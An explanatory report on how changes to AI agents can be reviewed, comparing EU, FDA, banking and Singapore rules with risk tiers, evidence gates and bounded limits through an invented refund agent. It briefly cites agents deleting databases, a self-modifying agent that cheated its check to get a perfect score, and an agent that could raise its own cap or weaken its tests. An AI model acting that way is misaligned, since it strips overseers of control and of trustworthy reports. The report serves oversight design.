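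Companies do not have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products that already have EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under Article 111(2), the requirements generally apply to systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

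### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers agree on future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) when they apply to sell a device. Without a plan, a manufacturer needs a new application each time it wants to modify an authorised device significantly, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

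A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. As an invented example, suppose a program marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. It finds 90% of fractures and raises false alarms on 10% of healthy wrists. Hospitals keep buying new X-ray machines, whose images look slightly different. The manufacturer could propose this plan:

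- Planned modification: retrain the program on images from new machines, for the same patients and the same purpose.
- Testing protocol: test each version on 1,000 images that it did not learn from. Release it only if it finds at least 90% of fractures and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy wrists, on every type of machine.
- Impact assessment: explain the benefit of working on new machines, the risk that results get worse for some patients, such as children, and how the tests would reveal this.

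Under the plan, a version that finds 92% of fractures with 9% false alarms can go to hospitals. One that finds 94% but has 13% false alarms fails the test, so hospitals keep the old version. Extending the program to detect bone tumours falls outside the plan, however well it scores. According to Mondaq, updates within an authorised plan need no new application, but some other modifications still do.

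Retraining a program that reads X-rays changes the numbers that determine how it reads them, so retraining is a logic change under the definitions used so far. The FDA reviews the limits and tests in the manufacturer's plan once, and the manufacturer then applies them to each new version. This avoids repeated reviews, but any mistake in the plan affects every update made under it.

In the shop, the manager could approve a plan that lets the agent add one day to the refund period for any courier that marks parcels as delivered before they arrive. The agent would need evidence from at least 20 parcels, and extra refunds would have to stay below $100 a week when it replays past claims. The 31-day rule for one courier's parcels would then take effect without another review, but the 60-day rule would still need the manager's approval.

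The plan would not have prevented the later fault, in which the 31-day rule also matched a new courier with a similar name. The shop had never used that courier, so the replay contained none of its parcels and the rule would have passed. A plan is most useful when people can predict both the kinds of change and how they might fail, which is easier for a program that reads X-rays than for an agent that writes its own tools.

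### Measured effects in bank credit models

Banks must fund part of their lending with their own capital so that they can absorb losses. Under the internal ratings based (IRB) approach in EU law, large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The models produce a total in which riskier loans count for more, and the minimum capital is 8% of this risk-weighted total before extra buffers. If a new version of a model lowers the total by €1 billion, the minimum falls by €80 million, so a bank can gain from a model that underestimates risk.

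The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) requires banks to get the supervisor's permission for material changes to their internal risk models. They must notify the supervisor of some other changes at least two months in advance, and may report the rest afterwards, at least once a year. The regulation lists many changes by type. For example, a new definition of when a borrower has defaulted needs permission whatever its effect. The regulation also sets numerical thresholds, so a change that is not on the permission list may still need permission because of its size.

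A change needs permission if it lowers the risk-weighted total for the loans the model covers by at least 15%, or the whole bank's total by at least 1.5%. For a smaller change that lowers the total for the model's loans by at least 5%, the bank must give notice in advance. The table applies these thresholds to an invented bank with a total of €100 billion.

| Change in a model's risk-weighted total | Fall for the model | Fall for the bank | What the thresholds require |
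|---|---|---|---|
| €8 billion to €7.8 billion | 2.5% | 0.2% | Report afterwards |
| €8 billion to €7.2 billion | 10% | 0.8% | Notice two months before |
| €8 billion to €6.8 billion | 15% | 1.2% | Permission |
| €40 billion to €38.4 billion | 4% | 1.6% | Permission |

These thresholds apply only to falls, because the supervisor is concerned about banks holding too little capital. For models of trading risk, the same regulation covers both rises and falls, and requires the bank to compare results with and without the change for up to 15 business days.

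A threshold of this kind would require approval for the shop's 60-day rule. If the shop normally pays $7,500 a week in refunds, an extra $3,500 is a rise of 47%. The 31-day rule would not raise the total, because staff already granted those claims. But a threshold that counted only rises would not require approval for a faulty rule that refused refunds to honest customers. Whether to count rises or falls depends on whom the approver is supposed to protect.

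The regulation's lists also include some data changes. A bank must give notice before it changes its models' data sources or starts using data pooled with other banks. It must also give notice before changing which years of data a model learns from, except when it adds the latest observations each year.

The regulation also covers two sorting problems that arose in the shop. A bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and if it is unsure which group a change belongs to, it must choose the strictest. The bank first classifies the change itself, much as an agent might label its own changes, and for some criteria it also defines what counts as a significant effect. But it must document its reasons, and the supervisor can reclassify the change as material during the two months' notice.

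### Fewer approvals in the proposed banking rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts such standards, has proposed requiring permission for fewer changes. Its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) explains that applications had taken up so much of supervisors' time that banks waited too long to introduce improvements and correct faults. Supervisors also had less time to investigate problems on their own initiative. The shop's manager faces a similar trade-off, although the report describes delay rather than careless approval.

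The EBA sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's cover note *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The 2014 regulation, as amended in 2015, still applies until the Commission adopts the new text and it enters into force.

Under the draft, fewer kinds of change would automatically need permission, whatever their measured effect. Replacing a simple statistical model with a much more complex one, such as a neural network, still would. Many other changes, such as giving a borrower's income more weight, would usually need only advance notice unless they crossed a threshold or fundamentally changed how the model ranks borrowers.

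The EBA considered relying on the thresholds alone, but estimated that about 70% of the material changes from the previous three years would then no longer have counted as material, which it thought unjustified. It also points out that some fundamental changes show their effect only at another stage of the business cycle. A model tested on data from good years may look harmless until a recession. The shop's replay of past claims has the same weakness.

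The draft also tightens the rule against splitting changes. Changes of the same kind, or changes that a bank makes at the same time, would normally count as one. A bank could still divide a change that takes more than a year to introduce, if it notified the supervisor of the plan. But if one change affects several models, the bank would check each model separately. Suppose three models each cover €10 billion at the invented bank, and a change lowers each by €1 billion. The bank's total falls by 3%, twice the permission threshold, but each model lowers it by only 1%. Under the numerical thresholds alone, the change would need advance notice but not permission.

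Under the draft, the rule for changing the checks themselves depends on whether the change weakens them. A bank would have to give notice before removing a test of a model or lowering the pass mark, but could generally report a stricter test afterwards. In the shop, the same principle would let the agent add an alert for unusually high refunds on its own but require it to tell the manager before removing one.

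The draft also clarifies when new data changes a model. If a bank enters a borrower's latest income and the existing model calculates a new rating, the bank has only updated the data. If it uses new records to recalibrate the model, which means adjusting the model's estimates to fit them, it has changed the model, even if new data was the only reason. The same loan record can therefore be part of a data update or a model change, depending on whether the bank uses it to rate a borrower or to recalibrate the model. This is close to the report's distinction between data and logic. The shop's claim records would count as data until someone used them to retrain the fraud model.

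A bank may also need permission to use a model for a new group of borrowers, even if nobody changes the model. Under the draft, the bank would have to show that the data behind the model represents the new group. It would also need permission if the new loans added 15% or more to the risk-weighted total that the model covers. The tool for removing personal information failed after this kind of reuse, when an agent applied it to medical records.

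### Singapore's guidance for agents

The rules above predate most autonomous agents or concern other software. Singapore has written guidance specifically for organisations that use agents. Its digital ministry launched the guidance in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May and updated it in June. The framework makes recommendations and does not create a system of official permissions.

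IMDA recommends that organisations decide when an agent must wait for a person's approval. Its examples include high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour and lets users add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS would have needed approval under this guidance, although neither agent changed its own logic.

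The shop's ceiling on automatic refunds fits IMDA's approach. If the payments example were applied literally, the manager would have to approve every $80 refund. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, and it accepts that people cannot watch every step when agents do a large volume of work.

IMDA judges whether a change is reversible by its consequences as well as by whether someone can restore the earlier record. A meeting is easy to reschedule, but a change that leads to a contract or sale may create obligations that remain after the organisation corrects the record. A wrong refund rule may also create obligations that remain after the organisation corrects the rule.

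Separate recommendations cover changes to the agent itself and grade the review by risk. Minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may get a lighter review. A new model or more autonomy may need a full review, and changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment. It is unclear where the refund rule fits in these grades. If the rule is a sentence in the agent's prompt, changing "30 days" to "60 days" looks like a small refinement but affects every later claim, so the shop would have to grade the edit by its effect.

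IMDA also recommends enforcing approvals through software where possible and refusing an action if the approver is unavailable. It advises organisations to check whether approvers respond too quickly or almost never reject anything. Planting errors, as in Anthropic's study, would be a better test.

### Which changes each approach would hold

The table applies the four approaches to changes in the shop. For illustration, we assume that the refund agent is a high-risk system under the AI Act, that the manager has agreed to the one-day plan and planned the yearly retraining, and that the shop has adapted the banking thresholds to its refund total. The banking column follows the EBA's draft where the draft clarifies the current rules.

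| Change | AI Act | FDA-style plan | Bank-style rules | Singapore's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one delivery date | Pass | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| Refund period of 31 days for one courier | Probably pass | Pass, within the plan | Report afterwards | Lighter review |
| Refund period of 60 days for everyone | Probably pass | Hold | Hold | Depends on the shop's grading |
| Retrain the fraud model on the past year's claims | Pass if planned | Pass if it meets the tests | Report afterwards if the effect is small | Perhaps a full review |
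| Load 2,000 wrong prices | Probably pass | Pass | Pass | Hold if the shop treats it as high-stakes or unusual |

The approaches differ most on the 60-day rule, partly because they protect different things. The shop could combine them by letting the agent make small changes within an agreed plan and holding for approval any rule whose replay shows a large change in refunds. The manager wouldn't have to decide whether a rule is data or logic, but someone would have to choose suitable limits and tests beforehand.

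The wrong prices are harder to catch because the banking thresholds apply to changes in a model, not to the ordinary records it reads. The price list would fall outside them even if it had a very large effect on the shop's income. However, banking supervisors also approve data collection and controls. The shop's manager could likewise approve the procedure for importing price lists, including a check that each supplier still quotes prices in the same unit. The import software would then stop the faulty list, in which a price per box had become a price per item, without the manager having to read 2,000 prices.

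## Can tests or graded tiers replace the two-way split?

Checking the units in a supplier's price list can prevent a costly mistake without anyone deciding whether the update is data or logic. Other proposals apply the same idea to an agent's changes in general. Some developers grade changes by risk, some keep a change only if it passes tests, and some let the agent adjust a value within a range that a person has approved.

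### Grading changes by risk

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends three tiers for changes to an agent:

| Tier | Examples | What the change needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automatic tests |
| Medium | New tools, restructured prompts, model settings | Automatic tests and peer review |
| High | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model, changes to guardrails (the checks that restrict the agent) | Automatic tests and several approvers, including a technical lead and a business owner |

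The tests run first, so reviewers only see changes that pass. After release, a drop in measured quality triggers an automatic rollback. AWS warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies.

Suppose the refund agent proposes 100 changes a month, of which 80 are low-risk, 15 medium and five high. If the tests cost $1 for every change, peer review costs $8 for each medium-risk change and joint approval costs $120 for each high-risk one, the shop spends $100 + $120 + $600 = $820. Having a manager review all 100 changes at $60 each would cost $6,000, and she would have 100 requests to read instead of five.

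UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on controlling agents, grades actions by their effects rather than by which part of the agent changes. The shop examples are this report's own.

| Effect | Default control | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Automatic | Look up an order |
| Reversible, in a private copy | Automatic, with a diff | Draft a new refund rule |
| Reversible, but shared with others | Notify people | Post a draft price list for staff |
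| Consequences outside the system | A person approves the exact action | Put the refund rule or price list into use |
| Irreversible or destructive | Two people, or an emergency procedure | Delete the order database |

This scheme covers the harmful data changes that are missed when only logic changes need approval. One person would have to approve the 2,000 wrong prices before they reached customers, and two people would have had to approve the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. AWS's tiers cover neither case because they apply only to changes to the agent. But like Singapore's guidance on payments, the scheme would require approval for every refund if the shop applied it literally.

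The two schemes also differ on what to do when an approver doesn't respond. AWS suggests approving low-risk changes automatically and sending higher-risk ones to a backup approver. UT Austin teaches that an operator's absence should never count as permission. The difference may be small, because AWS's low tier has no human approver to wait for. It would matter if the shop added an approver to that tier and a sorter had put the 60-day refund rule there by mistake.

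### Can a small change in wording be low-risk?

AWS reserves its low tier for edits that cannot materially change the agent's behaviour. The 60-day refund rule shows that a tiny edit can fail this condition, and even edits that seem not to affect the agent's decisions can have unexpected effects.

Anthropic had this problem with Claude Code in April 2026. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added two sentences to the system prompt to keep the model's messages short. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm, so Anthropic released the change on 16 April. While investigating complaints about quality, it removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the sentences on 20 April.

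Moving the edit to AWS's medium tier might not have helped, because a request for shorter messages would look harmless to a reviewer too. Another fault behind the complaints, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, had passed several human and automated code reviews. Anthropic responded mainly by committing to more testing. It promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a trial period and gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

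Experiments suggest the effect of wording depends on what the model is doing. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports a pilot of 80 runs in which two models worked without a set task and researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. One model probed the boundaries of its environment in about three turns per run under the original wording, but almost never under the new wordings. The lack of a task probably made the wording matter more.

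Other results are more reassuring. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on a small open model, tested three models on science, general knowledge and maths questions, using prompts with different wording and layout. For all three, the standard deviation in accuracy across prompts was below two percentage points. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared an explicit version of a prompt with one that stated only the goal, and the rate of safe tool use differed significantly for only one of six models. But prompts that differed more in meaning, for example by stressing safety or encouraging tool use, changed that rate by 21 to 57 points, depending on the model.

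Most small edits may therefore be harmless, but a shop that relies on the low tier needs tests for the behaviour it cares about. If it tests only whether the agent answers politely, a reworded refund rule could pass and still lead to wrong payments.

### Letting tests decide

An evidence gate automatically lets a change persist only if it passes preset tests. Its decision depends on measured results, whereas Ouroboros's model reviewers assess the proposed text. Tests aren't subject to the fatigue that affects human reviewers, and neither is the classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.

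Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate of this kind for rules that an agent writes for itself. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer whose parcel arrived two days later than the courier's records show. The system would handle the mistake as follows:

1. A separate evaluation service scores the agent's work after each turn. It flags a problem if the scores stay low without improving, or fall well below their earlier best. If a closer check finds a specific failure, such as a wrong tool call, the system saves the session as a test case.
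2. The system posts a notice outside the conversation. The agent reads it, examines the failure and writes a rule, such as "pay the claim if the customer disputes the delivery date".
3. The rule takes effect provisionally so that the gate can measure what it does.
4. The gate replays up to three past failures of the same kind with the new rule. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions that scored well on at least some measures.
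5. The gate keeps the rule if it helps with a past failure and makes nothing else noticeably worse. Otherwise it discards the rule.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the last step applies two conditions:

change in the target score ≥ 0.05 in at least one failure case

change in every score > −0.05 in every replayed case

In the shop, the new rule might raise the score for the wrongly refused claim from 0.3 to 0.8, which meets the first condition. But suppose that in a protected case, a customer claimed on day 45 and disputed the date without evidence. The agent rightly refused that claim, but under the new rule it would pay. The score for that case falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the gate discards the rule.

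This kind of conflict was common in the experiments. Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on office, command-line and customer-service tasks, with and without the system, for 16 comparisons. The gate discarded 46% of the 2,306 rules the agents proposed, including 383 rejected at replay. Of those 383, 211 (55%) fixed the original failure but damaged a protected case. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed the original failure would have accepted all 211.

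The effect on the agents' work was small. Average task scores rose in all 16 comparisons, but the increase was statistically clear in only two. One was on retail customer-service tasks, the closest match to the refund agent, where Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 0.669 to 0.701. The share of tasks it completed in all four attempts stayed at 10.7%. The researchers did not test the same system with every rule accepted at once, so they cannot attribute the gains to the gate.

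The gate was much weaker when it could not replay old sessions. Without replay, it monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the original failure stops or becomes rarer, but it does not check whether anything else gets worse. On the command-line tasks, where replay was impossible, the gate accepted all 70 proposed rules. A shop using this method would also risk paying real customers under a provisional rule during the trial, which an approval gate avoids.

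Rules that work individually can also hurt performance when combined. In one comparison, every rule had passed its own test, but as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, the agent went from slightly better than the unmodified version to slightly worse. The rules may have conflicted, or the extra text may have distracted the model. The system retests all its active rules together, but this check could miss a small decline spread over many tasks.

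The tests also raised total spending to 1.72 times that of the unmodified agents, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. Customers might accept a slower refund decision, but the delay would be awkward in a live chat.

### How much evidence is enough?

Replaying at most five sessions leaves a lot to chance, because a model may handle the same case differently each time. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a statistical test that compares the old and new versions of an agent's skill on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where the results differ.

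Suppose a new refund procedure corrects five decisions in a set of sample claims but spoils three that the old one got right. A gate based only on the average score would accept the new procedure, because the average improves. But if each of the eight changed decisions were equally likely to be better or worse, at least five would be better 36% of the time. Eight corrections and no spoiled decisions would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time, so that result would be much stronger evidence that the new procedure is better.

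Wang and colleagues' gate accepts an edit only if the result is unlikely to be due to chance and the edit breaks few previously solved tasks. It can also give each broken task more weight than each newly solved one. They compared it with a gate that accepted any increase in the average score, across 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With their gate, accepted edits broke a smaller share of previously solved tasks in 19 combinations and the same share in the other. On a maths benchmark with DeepSeek-V4, their gate cut that share from 36.5% to zero and raised the final score from 34.15 to 48.78.

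A small shop may not have enough varied cases to pass such a test, so strictly requiring a pass would also block some useful changes. Even with plenty of cases, a test can mislead if the agent has tuned its change to them. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that edited itself overnight and then checked its edits on tasks it had held in reserve. On most nights the reserved tasks did not confirm the improvement, and the agent withdrew its edits.

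An evidence gate can cover memory as well as rules. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) treats each lesson from experience as a hypothesis. The agent saves the lesson only after tests check whether it helps on other tasks, where it fails, and whether it harms anything that already worked. In the shop, one such test could apply the lawyer note to a claim from day 45.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

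Rejecting every change that makes something worse can also rule out useful experiments. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code under a looser rule. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. In practice, most changes can't be proven to help, so the researchers tested each new version on programming tasks instead.

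The system begins with one agent and archives every new version that can still edit code, even if it scores low. It then chooses a version from the archive to modify next, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights did not change, and the gains came from better tools and methods, such as making several attempts and choosing the best.

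Two ancestors of Zhang and colleagues' best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. A gate like Tayebati and colleagues' might have discarded them. These setbacks were acceptable because the agents worked in sealed-off environments without real users. A shop could experiment the same way on copies of old claims, then apply a stricter gate before any version handles a real claim.

Their work also shows how an agent can satisfy a measure without doing the task. In a separate experiment, the system tried to stop a model from claiming to have used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by getting around the check without fixing the problem. Such cheating was more common when the agent could see the checking code. The refund agent could also do well on sample claims by learning the expected answers, so the shop should keep some claims hidden from it.

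Even if the agent can't cheat the tests, a person has to decide what the shop wants them to measure, and that choice largely determines which rules pass the gate. If the shop scores refund rules by customer ratings, the 60-day rule will probably pass. If it scores them by money saved, a rule that denies refunds to honest customers might pass.

### Freedom within approved limits

The manager can approve a range for a numerical setting once and let the agent choose values within it, much as the FDA approves a change plan.

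Take the limit on automatic refunds, which is $50. The agent may want to raise it when staff have a long queue of claims. The manager could approve these terms:

- Cap: the limit must stay between $50 and $200.
- Maximum daily change: the limit may move by at most $10 a day.
- Automatic rollback: if automatic refunds exceed $5,000 in any seven days, the harness restores the $50 limit and keeps it there until the manager has investigated.

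When the agent proposes an increase, the harness calculates:

new limit = the smallest of $200, yesterday's limit + $10, and the proposed limit

If the agent proposes $500 on a busy Monday, the limit rises only to $60. Reaching $200 would take at least 15 days, which gives staff time to notice problems while the amounts are still fairly small.

With a limit of $50, the agent pays 60 claims a week, worth $1,800. Suppose another 25 claims a week are between $50 and $200 and average $100. With the $200 limit, the agent would pay 85 claims, worth $4,300, and staff would handle 15 instead of 40. If the harness checks the total after every payment, the agent can pay at most $5,200 in seven days before the rollback, even if every claim is false. The manager knows this figure when she approves the terms.

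The cap also keeps payments below $250, the point at which the payment tool starts paying some customers twice, though this would be luck if nobody knew about the fault. Before the manager approves the range, the shop should run sample claims at each of the 151 whole-dollar limits from $50 to $200. The CrowdStrike and Google failures show why testing only the values already in use isn't enough.

Bounded freedom is less useful when a problem doesn't affect the figure that triggers the rollback. If a tenth of the money paid out under the $200 limit goes to false claims, the shop loses $430 a week while the total stays below the $5,000 trigger. Staff could check a sample of payments and trigger a rollback if too many are wrong. That would prevent further losses but wouldn't recover the money already lost.

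Many changes don't have a natural range either. A new software package has no safe middle value, and neither does the note about lawyers. Developers can limit the size of a text edit, as in SkillOpt, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues describe. The limit stops an agent from rewriting too much of a skill at once, but it wouldn't stop the change from 30 days to 60.

IT departments have long approved some changes in advance. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for managing IT services, calls these standard changes. Metro State's *Change Enablement* defines them as low-risk, routine changes that follow a documented procedure and do not need a new assessment each time. Atlassian's *change management* lists adding storage and replacing a failing router with an identical one as examples. Other changes go through assessment and authorisation.

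The refund limit is similar because the manager approves a type of change instead of each instance. But a technician who replaces a router follows fixed steps to a known result, whereas the agent chooses a new value. Under ServiceNow's *Change types* (2024), a standard change should also have a proven record, and UNC-Chapel Hill's *ITS Unit Standard on IT Change Management* requires its risk to be "always well understood". Raising a refund limit that has never been above $50 meets neither condition. The manager could approve the first few increases one at a time, then pre-authorise the range once staff have seen how the higher limits work.

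### Changes that still need a person

Whichever method the shop uses, a person should still approve changes to the tests, the limits and the gate itself. Otherwise, an agent could raise its own cap from $200 to $500, and the cap would not limit it. AWS places changes to guardrails in its high tier, and Tayebati and colleagues keep the evaluator, the gate and the saved cases out of the agent's reach.

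Some researchers want to relax this restriction. Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change the process that selects and archives them, but suggest letting future agents improve it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that already let an agent edit its own procedure for making changes. This may lead to larger gains in research, but in a shop, a good test result would be less convincing if the agent had helped design the test.

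A saved note can also belong in this group. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats a prompt or memory rule that governs future improvements as part of the system that updates the agent. Suppose the refund agent saves the note "test new refund rules only on claims under $50". The note would weaken every later test, so it should need the manager's approval.

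The evaluator sometimes needs correcting too. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that the models scoring agents wrongly marked them down for using the system's own diagnostic tools. This error appeared in 14% of the scoring explanations they sampled, and the rate fell to 0.17% after they added guidance to the evaluator's prompt. The correction was sensible, but an agent able to edit that prompt could have told the evaluator to ignore real mistakes.

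The manager may not spot such a weakness by reading the new instructions. Before she approves a change to the tests, the gate could run the new tests on proposals she has already rejected. The results would show her whether any of those proposals, such as the 60-day refund rule, would now pass.
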